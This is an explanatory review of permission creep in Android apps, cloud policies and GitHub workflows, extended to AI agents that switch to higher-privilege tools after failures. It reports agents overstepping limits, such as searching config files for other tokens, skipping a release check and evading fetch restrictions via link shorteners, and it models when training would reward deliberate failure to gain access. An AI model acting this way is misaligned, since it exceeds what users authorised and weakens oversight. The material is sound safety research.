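Suppose a developer withholds a function from users until they grant a permission. If half of them grant it, this is profitable only when the permission is worth more to the developer than a user without it. If 90 percent grant it, the permission only has to be worth more than a ninth as much. Users who readily grant access to get an app working therefore make it profitable to withhold functions even for data of little value.

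Researchers have measured accidental failures better than deliberate ones. Fang, Han and colleagues, in *revDroid*, analysed the code of 248 popular apps soon after Android 6.0 appeared. In 70 percent of them, the code did not handle a missing permission for at least one operation that needed it, so the app could crash. They also cite an earlier experiment in which only 39 of 662 apps (5.9 percent) crashed when researchers ran them with permissions removed. The share of apps that crashed for ordinary users was probably between these two figures, because running an app for a short time misses much of its code, while searching the code also finds operations that few users ever trigger.

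Most of these crashes were probably bugs, because developers had written the apps for a system in which users couldn't refuse individual permissions. Malicious apps handled refusals better, and only 27 percent of 132 malware samples had the same flaw. Fang and colleagues believe the malware's developers wanted it to keep running with whatever access it still had. A developer who wants as much data as possible may therefore do better with an app that keeps working when users refuse permissions.

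Developers could also delay run-time prompts by continuing to build for an older version of Android. According to *Intra-Library Collusion* (2017), about 64 percent of apps without run-time support had been updated since Android 6.0 came out. Their latest update came 353 days after the release on average, so most of these developers had had time to add support. The paper suggests they had little incentive to do so.

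Evidence of deliberate pressure is limited. Wang and colleagues collected 1,031 permission requests from 600 popular Chinese apps, of which 873 came with an explanation from the developer. They judged 18 explanations (2 percent) manipulative, including claims that the user "must authorize for normal use". But they assessed only the wording and did not report whether the apps stopped working after a refusal. Their count would include apps that made such claims but still worked after a refusal, and miss apps that closed without giving a reason, so 2 percent is a poor estimate of how many apps withhold functions.

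### How users respond

Users are much more willing to grant a permission if they think the app needs it. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), 36 people reviewed requests their phones had handled without asking them. They would have blocked 35 percent of the 423 requests. Nineteen said they would block a request because the app didn't need the access, and 31 said they would allow at least one because the app did need it. A developer can create that need artificially by making an unrelated function depend on the permission.

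Studies in which refusing a permission has no consequences probably overestimate how often people would refuse. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants knew their refusals would not affect their apps. The researchers expected fewer refusals if people lost app features by refusing.

Prange and colleagues recorded permission changes on the phones of 132 Android users for two weeks in 2022. Participants gave reasons for 440 permission grants and could choose more than one. They wanted to enable a feature in 227 cases, were responding to a request from the app in 117, and hadn't thought about it in 106. This is consistent with people widening access after a failure, although the study doesn't report how many of these features had first failed because of a missing permission.

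The same phones recorded 1,802 withdrawals of permissions and only 1,064 grants, so permissions did not simply accumulate. But not all the withdrawals were deliberate, because newer versions of Android let users grant some permissions for one occasion only and automatically remove permissions from unused apps. The study also asked participants about permissions every day, which may have prompted some of them to remove permissions. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), by contrast, 57.9 percent of users said they had never removed a permission, because they saw no reason to, didn't know how or had never thought of it.

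### Limits on asking again

An app that could repeat a request indefinitely might eventually wear the user down. Since Android 11, released in 2020, a second refusal normally has the same effect as choosing "don't ask again", as CommonsWare's *Multiple Rejections = Denial* explains. If the app makes another request, Android reports a refusal without showing a prompt. On iOS, one refusal is generally enough to stop further prompts. On both systems, the user can still change the decision in the settings.

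These rules limit only the system's own prompts. Developers can show their own screen first and trigger the system prompt only if the user agrees, so a refusal on the developer's screen doesn't count towards the limit. An app can also stop working and send the user to the settings page. Apple's store rules forbid developers from forcing people to consent to unnecessary data access, but a reviewer has to notice the problem and decide what counts as unnecessary.

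The operating system sets no such limit on consent banners for advertising. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) tested 576 Android apps that used a common advertising-industry system for recording consent. Fifteen of them (2.6 percent) saved the user's choice only if it was yes, so anyone who refused saw the banner again at every launch. That is a small share, and some of these cases may be programming errors that happen to favour the developer.

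The effect of Android's two-refusal rule is unclear. A useful test would compare how often the same apps eventually obtained a permission before and after Android 11, and count how many began to withhold functions instead. Google shows developers how often users refuse their requests, alongside figures for similar apps. But according to Android Developers' *Permission Denials*, these statistics record only the user's final decision on each permission that day. A user who refuses once and gives in an hour later counts as having granted the permission, so the figures can hide the pressure the rule is meant to limit.

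Android keeps blocking the same request until the user changes the setting, so its limit on repeated refusals lasts longer than those in Codex and Claude Code.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

App users and people who supervise agents face a similar choice when they get a permission request. Refusing has an immediate consequence, such as a missing feature or a failed build, and one approval can grant more access than they intended.

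App users and people who use agents have different relationships with the party requesting access. An app's developer may profit from data that the user would rather keep private, so a broken feature can be a deliberate way to get the user to grant access. The engineer in the invented company wants the build repaired as much as she wants the agent to do the work, and the failure can happen without anyone planning it. Whether an agent could learn to fail in order to gain access is a separate question about training.

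Apps also have far fewer permissions to accumulate. Taylor and Martinovic tracked 24 dangerous permissions, each covering a broad type of access. The invented company's 50 repositories alone allow 100 permissions if reading and writing are separate, and connecting the agent to email or a database would add more. An agent's scope can therefore keep growing long after an app has no more permissions to request. It can also grow faster, because an app's requests change only when the developer releases an update, while an agent may be refused access several times in an hour.

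The biggest difference between apps and agents is how easily someone can identify excess permissions. An app's code stays the same between updates, so Stowaway could search it for every operation that might need a permission. An agent has no finished program to search in this way, because its work depends on instructions that may change every day. A permission it hasn't used for a month may be unnecessary, or the next day's task may need it.

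## Unused and unplanned permissions in the cloud

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and databases, and each provider has an identity and access management system that determines what every person or program may do. When an agent works in a company's cloud account, the provider can log the agent's requests. Comparing those logs with the permissions the company granted shows which permissions went unused.

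### One policy before and after a denial

Amazon Web Services keeps permissions in policies, short texts that an administrator can attach to an identity such as a person, a program or an agent. Each statement in a policy specifies an identity, some actions, some resources and whether to allow or deny those actions (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, *Permissions on the Loose*, 2026). Amazon refuses any request that no statement allows.

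Suppose a program at the invented company reads build reports from a bucket, a container for files in Amazon's storage service, S3. The policy attached to the program has one statement:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::build-reports/*"
```

The program then tries to save a summary in the same bucket. Amazon returns an access-denied error, because saving a file requires a different action, s3:PutObject. Adding that action to the statement would fix the problem, but a hurried engineer writes this instead:

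```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:*",
"Resource": "*"
```

The asterisks are wildcards. The first allows every S3 action, and the second allows those actions on every resource in the account. The program can now save the summary, but it can also delete whole buckets and make private files public. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 106 S3 actions in one part of their paper and 229 in another, so the first wildcard allows at least 104 actions that the program doesn't need.

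The second wildcard multiplies the number of excess permissions. The comparison of possible policies below assumes that the company has 50 buckets and counts only permissions to read, write and delete files.

| Policy | Permissions held | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original (the task fails) | 1 | 0 |
| Add s3:PutObject for this bucket | 2 | 0 |
| Allow every S3 action on files in this bucket | 3 | 1 |
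| Allow every S3 action on every bucket | 150 | 148 |

A wildcard also covers buckets and actions that don't exist yet. When the company creates its 51st bucket, the program gains three more of these permissions without anyone granting them.

*CloudFix* (2025), a paper on repairing cloud policies, describes "s3:*" as a common workaround that administrators use to avoid denials and then narrow step by step, but it doesn't measure how often they narrow it. Broad permissions do remain in published code. Of the 789 applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed, 114 had both a wildcard for all of a service's actions and one for every resource. Only ten allowed every action on every service. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) likewise found that statements granting all privileges were very rare in public configuration files.

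### Two meanings of drift

Writers on cloud security use "drift" for two problems. In the first, the live configuration doesn't match the written one. Many companies describe their cloud setup in files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the live setup match. If an engineer changes the live setup directly, for instance on the provider's website, the files are out of date. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting such mismatches, notes that software bugs can also cause them while a tool is creating resources.

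Urgent repairs are a common reason for direct changes. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at a major cloud provider for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. The staff said engineers bypassed the infrastructure-as-code files during incidents, because a direct change was faster, and also while tuning performance or debugging. Drift followed when nobody copied the change back into the files. The researchers, several of whom worked at Amazon, were building a tool for this problem and don't report how often it occurs.

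This kind of drift can remove a grant or hide it, depending on how an engineer makes the change. If she edits a policy that Terraform manages, the next Terraform run restores the old version, and the program fails again. If she creates a separate policy, Terraform doesn't track it and leaves it in place. Yang and colleagues' tool, NSync, reads the provider's logs and updates the Terraform files to include manual changes. That prevents the repeat failure, but it could make an emergency grant part of the official configuration unless somebody reviews the update.

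In the second meaning, granted permissions go unused. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* (2022) calls these "dormant permissions". It says they accumulate as an organisation changes because people rarely trim policies, but it offers this as background and doesn't measure it.

Either problem can occur without the other. A wildcard in the Terraform files matches the live setup even if the program never uses most of what it allows. A permission that an engineer added by hand may be missing from the files even though the program depends on it every day.

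### How much access goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege: cloud identities used only 1 percent of their permissions, and 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. The first figure measures permission use, but the second depends on whether a file contained a particular setting.

The 1 percent figure comes from the 2023 edition of Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which says that customers could grant more than 40,000 permissions across the major cloud platforms. The finding covered both people and workloads (programs with their own identities), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the result. When announcing the report, Microsoft vice president Simons (2023) offered a free risk assessment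 through the company's own permissions product.

A permission counted as "excess" here if the identity had not used it, which is easier to measure than whether the identity needed it. The result depends heavily on administrators. Suppose an ordinary identity has 20 permissions and uses ten, while an administrator has 40,000 and uses 400. Together they use about 1 percent of their permissions, even though the first uses half of its own. In 2024, Microsoft reported that more than 50 percent of cloud identities had access to all permissions and resources. If so, a very low rate of use is almost inevitable, because no ordinary job involves tens of thousands of operations.

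Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) gives a newer figure of 2 percent for the share of permissions used, based on 209 million identities that its product found in customers' clouds in 2023. It says these identities had been granted 51,000 permissions, half of them high-risk. The 51,000 is probably the number of different permissions, because 209 million identities would almost certainly have more individual grants than that. This would also fit the figure of over 40,000 a year earlier. It is therefore unclear whether an average identity used 2 percent of its own permissions or all the identities together used 2 percent of the different kinds.

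For this reason, the change from 1 to 2 percent is not good evidence of improvement. Earlier figures are no easier to compare. Microsoft's 2021 edition reported that more than 90 percent of identities used less than 5 percent of their permissions. Virtualization Review (2021) reported that the security company CloudKnox had carried out risk assessments at 150 organisations and found that more than 95 percent of identities on Amazon's cloud used less than 2 percent of their permissions. All these figures indicate that a great deal of access goes unused, but they come from companies' own customers or assessments and can't show how the access built up.

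Yeboah-Duako and Datta published a method that other researchers can check. They studied open-source applications made of small programs called functions, each of which runs on Amazon's cloud with its own permissions. Their tool, PrivLess, compares the permissions a function's code needs with those its policy grants, much as Stowaway did for Android apps.

By this measure, 47.7 percent of the applications had excess permissions. The median application held nine permissions and needed one, while on average applications held 683 and needed 2.4. The averages are so far apart because some applications used wildcards in their lists of actions. These 184 applications made up 23 percent of the sample but held about 98 percent of all the permissions.

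Even without these wildcards, 44.1 percent of applications had excess permissions. A more ordinary cause is a single policy shared by every function, which developers had written for 88.6 percent of all the applications. One application had five functions that shared a policy with six permissions. Each function needed only one permission, so together they held 30 and needed five. This can happen without any failure, because a developer may find one policy easier to write than five.

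PrivLess can miss calls that go through another company's code and so label a needed permission as excess. The researchers tested its smaller policies on 31 functions from several applications in a simulated version of Amazon's cloud, and 29 behaved as before. They traced one of the two failures to a call that PrivLess had missed.

### GitHub workflows and their default token

GitHub later narrowed the default behind the 99.8 percent figure, so its workflows show how changing a default affects access. A GitHub workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test a project whenever someone changes its code. Each job in a workflow receives a new access token, which expires when the job ends. The expiry resembles a lease, but it doesn't reduce the access available over time, because the next job's token has the same permissions.

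Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories for *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. At the time, a workflow's token could write to the repository by default, and developers could restrict it by adding a "permissions" field to the workflow file. Only 900 files had the field. The researchers classed the other 99.8 percent as over-privileged, reasoning that such automation should not normally be able to change code.

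The researchers did not check whether each workflow needed write access. Some certainly did, and the sample probably contained more of these than usual, because they found repositories through the activity of GitHub's bot account. Some of the 99.8 percent may also have had narrower tokens than the researchers assumed, because administrators could restrict the default for a whole repository or organisation through a separate setting that the workflow files would not show. GitHub (2021) had introduced that setting that April, along with the field.

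The data ended in July 2021, only about three months after developers got the new field. The 99.8 percent figure therefore mainly measures how few people had changed a broad default. It is poor evidence for the ratchet, which requires permissions to build up after the start.

On 2 February 2023, GitHub (2023) announced that workflow tokens would be read-only by default, but only for new customers and projects. Existing repositories kept their old setting, and new repositories in an existing organisation inherited that organisation's setting. A company that joined GitHub in 2020 could therefore keep creating repositories with write access for years. That June, according to OnMSFT (2023), GitHub released a tool that recommends narrower permissions and acknowledged in the announcement that a significant number of workflows still had tokens with full write access because of their default settings.

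GitHub's change to the default reduced the access that new customers started with but did little to reduce the access that existing customers already had. This supports the part of the ratchet argument that says access tends to stay in place once granted, but it doesn't show that failures had led to wider access.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), found that 71.2 percent of its workflows had no permissions field, and treated them as having full write access. That was a fair assumption in 2021, but after 2023 a workflow without the field might have a read-only token, so the percentage doesn't show how many tokens can write. The drop from 99.8 to 71.2 percent does suggest that more developers now use the field, although the samples differ.

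To test properly whether refused actions steadily push access upwards, researchers could compare organisations that joined GitHub just before and just after the default permissions changed. If they do, the newer organisations' access should gradually rise to match that of the older ones, but if most excess access comes from the default, the gap should last.

### What change histories show

Workflow files have dated histories, so researchers can also track permission changes directly. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues (2026) traced more than 267,000 workflow histories from November 2019 to August 2025. Edits to permissions made up less than 1 percent of all changes, and 81.6 percent of those edits were additions.

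That resembles the Android studies, in which developers added permissions more often than they removed them. But adding a line to a workflow can reduce its access, because once a file lists any permission, GitHub sets the unlisted ones to none. For example, if a workflow in an old repository can write to all ten categories that GitHub offered in 2021, adding the line "contents: read" leaves it able only to read the repository's contents. In a repository with the read-only default, adding "contents: write" gives the workflow's token more access.

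The most common addition for whole workflows was "contents: read". Additions for individual jobs were more varied and included several write permissions. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues interpret the additions as gradual refinement of the defaults, which seems right for whole workflows. The additions for individual jobs could include both permissions added after a failure and permissions added by careful developers who restrict the whole workflow and then give one job what it needs.

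The researchers also found bursts of edits, which would fit developers trying one fix after another. But these counts don't show which edits followed a refused action. No published study seems to have measured how often a denial preceded a broader policy, or how often somebody later narrowed that policy. The central claim that access widens after failures remains untested in the cloud, despite the large amount of unused access.

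GitHub would be a good place to test for permission creep after failures. Researchers could find workflow runs that failed for lack of a permission, then check whether the next edit to the workflow file granted more than the run needed. They could then follow the file for another year to see whether anyone removed the permission.

### Agents in workflows

Developers now run coding agents inside these workflows, so the old defaults apply to agents too. *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of such workflows, examined the safeguards in 9,265 of them. Of the workflows where an issue or comment could start the agent, 85 percent restricted who could start it, but only 19 percent set the token's permissions explicitly. The rest relied on the default, which may be read-only or allow writing. This is risky in older repositories, because text in an issue can contain malicious instructions even when a trusted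 person starts the agent.

Setting permissions for a job can still give some steps more access than they need, because all the steps share one token. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) call a job over-privileged if any step holds a permission that only another step needs. They found that 46.3 percent of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories met this definition. For example, if an agent summarises a change in one step and another program publishes the result in the next, the agent also has permission to publish.

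Many of these excess permissions were fairly harmless. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged and confirmed that 38 had excess permissions. When they ignored permissions to read data that was already public, the number fell to 14.

*SkillScope* (2026) measured what agents did rather than the permissions they held. It examined 68,312 skills, or packaged instructions for agents. For each suspicious action, the researchers used a model to judge whether the user's request authorised it, then ran the task again without the action. They counted an action as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or the task succeeded without it. About 9.6 percent of the skills contained at least one such action, and a manual check of 300 flagged skills supported about 94 percent of the findings.

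Sending a report to an outside service is excessive if the user asked only for a local summary, but necessary if the user asked to share it. Deleting the flagged actions from a test set of skills left the agent able to complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. Keeping the actions but making each one depend on the user's request let it complete all 249.

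## How agents choose more powerful tools after a failure

An agent can hold excess permissions for months without using them, but it may use them to switch to a more powerful tool when its usual one stops working. Several studies from 2026 tested how often agents make this switch, mostly in simulations.

### ToolPrivBench

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task has three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which can complete it alone. In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The lower-privilege tools follow ordinary enrolment procedures. The higher-privilege tools include one that lets an administrator force the enrolment and one that writes directly to the database.

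The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work the first time. None of the errors concerns permissions, so they give the agent no reason to think it needs more authority. In the enrolment scenario, the small model Qwen3-4B tried one ordinary tool, received an instruction to retry, and used the administrator's tool instead.

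The test is fair only if the lower-privilege tools are good enough. Two AI models checked every tool for this, and human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which a lower-privilege tool was not good enough.

Yang and colleagues measure the rate of over-privileged use, which is the share of scenarios in which the agent, within five turns, uses a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one. They also count how many different lower-privilege tools the agent tried before that point. In the enrolment scenario, it had tried one.

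Across eleven models, the rate ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. The only other models below 10 percent were GLM-5 (about 9 percent) and GPT-5.2 (9.7 percent), while six models exceeded 30 percent. Most models were more likely to choose tools that used administrator rights or skipped safety checks than tools that affected more people or systems than necessary. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 83.5 percent in scenarios about administrator rights, 87.1 percent for skipped checks and 37.4 percent for wider effects.

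Companies have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so these rates may not describe current agents.

### How the risk rises with each failure

GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so before any failure in five, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

| Lower-privilege tools already tried | Runs that switched at this stage | Most runs that could have reached it | Rate |
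|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 544 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 13 | 539 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 35 | 526 | 6.7% |

The last two rates are probably too low because the calculation assumes that every run without a switch went on to try another lower-privilege tool. Some runs ended earlier because GPT-5.2 gave up or successfully retried the same tool. If only half of the 526 runs had reached the final stage, the rate for that stage would be 13.3 percent.

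The rise is real, since more runs switched at each later stage even though fewer could reach it. But it doesn't prove that a second failure makes GPT-5.2 less careful, because runs in which it retried the same tool dropped out. The remaining runs may have involved scenarios in which it was more inclined to switch anyway.

Running the test without failures gives better evidence. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. For three small models, they also ran a version in which every tool worked the first time. In that version, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1 percent of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged rate of 56.6 percent when the lower-privilege tools failed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1 and 63.4 percent. Failures therefore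 caused most of the over-privileged use by these two models. Failures made no difference to the third model's rate. That model, Llama-3.1-8B, often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

### Switching later instead of retrying

The benchmark doesn't count a higher-privilege tool as over-privileged if the agent has tried all three lower-privilege tools once. But each of those tools would work on a second call, so the agent doesn't need the extra authority. Parkinson and colleagues also counted these later switches, which greatly changed the results for some models.

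| Model | Over-privileged rate, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged rate, Parkinson and colleagues | Higher-privilege tool at any point, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
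| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Kimi K2.5 used a higher-privilege tool in almost nine out of ten scenarios, although it looks fairly careful by the original measure. It usually tried the ordinary tools first, then switched to a higher-privilege one when it could have retried an ordinary one. The large gap between the two results for Llama shows that test details, such as the order of the tools and how researchers run the model, can matter a great deal.

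Claude chose more powerful tools at a low rate, but it also completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.9 percent for GPT-5.2, because it typically tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and then stopped and reported the problem. Stopping is safe, but it leaves the task unfinished, and a user who misreads the errors may see a reason to grant more access.

The agents in these tests already had all six tools, so the results measure how agents use the access they have, not whether they try to get more. The researchers also caused every failure, so the tests can't show whether an agent would fail deliberately. To test whether agents seek more access, researchers could give an agent only the three lower-privilege tools and a way to request the others, then count how often it makes a request after a temporary error. This setup would resemble how Codex works under its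 on-request policy.

The simulation may also exaggerate how well switching works, because its higher-privilege tools never fail. A real outage could affect the administrator's tool as well.

Unnecessary use of a permission can make permission creep harder to detect. If an agent uses an administrator's tool once after a brief outage, the logs will record the permission as used. A measure of excess permissions that counts unused ones, like Microsoft's, would then omit it, even though the task never needed it.

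### Instructions and privilege labels

To discourage agents from switching to more powerful tools, Yang and colleagues instructed them to prefer tools with the fewest permissions and, after a failure, to retry or use another tool at the same permission level. They found that this reduced switching, but less so after repeated failures.

Parkinson and colleagues tested the same instruction alongside labels that gave each tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show how the two differ. The second and third columns both count runs that used a higher-privilege tool.

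| What the model received | Switched before trying all three ordinary tools | Switched after trying all three | Finished with ordinary tools only | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels alone halved early switching, but most of the runs that avoided an early switch switched later. The instruction did more to keep the model on ordinary tools, probably because it also told the model to retry. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B still used a higher-privilege tool in 39.3 percent of scenarios.

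The instruction helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.2's overall use of higher-privilege tools fell from 16.0 to 4.8 percent. Qwen3-8B's early switching nearly halved, but its overall use of these tools rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.7 percent.

The labels didn't work just by adding text. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with notes about response time, early switching did not fall significantly for any model, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6 to 30.7 percent. But the real labels were unusually good, because their costs perfectly separated the two kinds of tool in every scenario. Two small models still responded to the labels when 30 percent of the costs were random. This suggests that labels needn't be perfect, but also that an agent may follow a wrong one. An outsider who could edit the labels might therefore steer the agent's choices.

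### Training agents to use less authority

General safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. After the training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8 percent of harmful requests, up from 21.6 percent, but its over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The other model's rate of over-privileged use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so a model trained to refuse harmful ones has no obvious reason to choose a different tool for it.

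Yang and colleagues therefore trained models directly on tool choice. The models first learned from 1,994 examples of careful behaviour, then practised on other tasks for rewards. A model earned 1 point for finishing a task with only lower-privilege tools, 0.3 for using a higher-privilege tool after trying all three lower-privilege ones, and −1 for using one before then. Small adjustments to the reward also encouraged short, efficient answers.

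This training cut Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But the reward has the same gap as the benchmark, since a model still earns some reward for switching to a more powerful tool after each ordinary tool has failed once. The training may therefore have delayed some switches instead of preventing them. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the trained models switched after those failures.

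In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks involving real commands and simulated services. Many of these tasks required some powerful actions, so the researchers set limits for each task rather than dividing the tools into good and bad ones. The limits covered six categories: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes.

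Software scores each action from 0 to 1 in every category, first from the command and again from its observed effects, and keeps the higher score. The excess in a category is then

excess = max(highest score during the task − limit for the task, 0)

Suppose the task is only to suggest a fix for a bug, so its limit for changing data is 0. If the agent edits a file and the edit scores 0.4, the excess is 0.4. If the task had been to make the edit and its limit were 0.5, the same action would produce no excess. The reward penalises excess, attempts at blocked actions and forbidden reads, but gives most of its positive weight to completing the task. It also includes a small bonus for correctly referring a problem to a person.

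Tu and Tu call the limits for a task its "sufficient-authority envelope". They reviewed the limits and recorded their reasons, but acknowledge that some of these judgments may be wrong. The limits therefore reflect what they considered sufficient, and may allow more permissions than the task needs.

The trained model made fewer excess-authority errors, meaning completed runs that used more authority than the task allowed. Across 2,896 runs of 500 new tasks, these errors fell from 132 (4.56 percent) to 23 (0.79 percent). The rate of safe success, meaning the agent completed the task correctly without such an error, rose from 64.36 to 98.48 percent.

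Safe success rose by 34 percentage points, mostly because the model completed more tasks. The share of runs that succeeded, safely or not, rose from about 69 to 99 percent, which accounts for about 30 of those points. The other four came from fewer excess-authority errors. The model did not become safer by refusing to work, but the gain reflects its general competence more than its restraint.

The results also come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, safe success was 61.7 percent before training, 97.6 percent after the best run, and about 86 percent after each of the other two. Tu and Tu chose the best run using tasks that were also in the final test, so repeating the training would probably give somewhat worse results.

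The improvement did not carry over to ToolPrivBench. With the default prompt, the over-privileged rate was 45.2 percent before training and 45.0 percent after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them written in the benchmark's style and including temporary failures. The rate fell to 38.05 percent, or 26.65 percent with an instruction to use the least privilege. Learning restraint in other tasks wasn't enough, so the model seems to have needed practice with temporary failures.

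### When the agent lacks permission

The errors in ToolPrivBench were temporary, unlike the refusal in the invented company, where the agent's token did not allow the action. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to real restrictions, using twelve newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only approved internet domains, could change files in only a few folders, and had no administrator rights. They were not told about the policy and learned of it only from errors.

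Agents rarely gave up on the 82 tasks that remained possible. They stopped early in 2.4 percent of runs without restrictions and 2.7 percent under the strictest policy. The success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent, mostly because more agents ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by one model and found that it often built the missing software from source or used substitute data. The study measured performance and cost, but did not test whether agents tried to gain more access.

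A refusal is weak evidence that a task needs wider access. The strictest policy broke the standard solution to 39 of the 89 tasks, but the researchers found another permitted solution for 32 of them. For those 32, widening the agent's access after the first refusal would have granted a permission the task didn't need.

The permitted route can be expensive, though. On two tasks the researchers studied closely, the median cost of a run roughly tripled. An organisation might reasonably grant one narrow permission to avoid the extra cost every time.

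### Failed steps in real work

Anthropic has described cases in which Claude responded to a failed step by doing something its user hadn't authorised. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked it. Anthropic reports no sign that Claude was aiming to make the report public. Publishing it there would have shared the file, but with far more people than the user had chosen.

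Another case comes closer to an attempt to obtain authority. After a login error, an agent searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic notes that those tokens could have been meant for a different task. If the agent had found and used one, its effective access would have grown without anyone approving it, so a record of approvals would not have shown the change. In a third case, a check before a software release failed, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

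Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The cases come from Anthropic's own incident log, and it used them to illustrate what the reviewer should block. They show that a failed step can lead an agent to try an unauthorised alternative, but not how often this happens, because Anthropic doesn't report how many failed uploads or logins ended harmlessly.

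Similar behaviour has since occurred on outside websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Retrying would have solved every task in ToolPrivBench, but it would not have been enough here because the obstacles were deliberate restrictions.

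## When training would reward an agent for failing

An agent had nothing to gain by failing on purpose in ToolPrivBench, but if a company widens access after failed tasks, an agent there could gain access that way. Whether an agent would learn to fail on purpose depends largely on which later rewards its training connects to a failure.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and a program or a person gives each attempt a numerical reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the agent as following a policy, a rule for choosing its next action. In a language-model agent, the policy depends on the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. It usually adds up rewards over an episode, often a single task, so training can reinforce an action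 because of a reward that comes much later in the episode.

### A condition for profitable failure

A simple condition, which is this reference's own, states when failing pays:

chance of wider access × gain per later task × number of later tasks that count > reward lost now

A later task counts if its reward affects how training adjusts the agent's behaviour in the current one.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and 0 for failing, and it could certainly complete the task, so failing loses 1 point. Failing has a 0.5 chance of bringing wider access, which would add 0.05 points to the average reward on each later task, for example by raising the success rate from 70 to 75 percent. The expected gain from failing is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 points per later task. Making up the lost point would take 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 later tasks, so training would reward failing only if it counted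 the rewards from more than 40.

Many training methods discount later rewards, which can prevent an agent from recovering a loss that would take 40 later tasks to make up. If each task counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, all future tasks together count as much as 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 undiscounted tasks, so failing never increases the agent's total discounted reward in this example. At 98 percent, they count as much as 49, which is more than the 40 needed, so failing does increase it.

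The loss can also be much smaller than 1. If the agent had only a 10 percent chance of completing the task, failing on purpose gives up 0.1 on average, and more than four later tasks are enough to outweigh that loss. The incentive is therefore strongest on tasks the agent would probably have failed anyway, where people would also find deliberate failure hardest to recognise.

### Four ways of training an agent

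| Training | Later rewards that count | Direct incentive to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Everything resets after each task | None | No |
| A simulated approver can widen access within a task | Those from the rest of the task | Yes, if failing makes approval more likely |
| The agent keeps learning across tasks | Those that the learning method connects to the failure | Possible |
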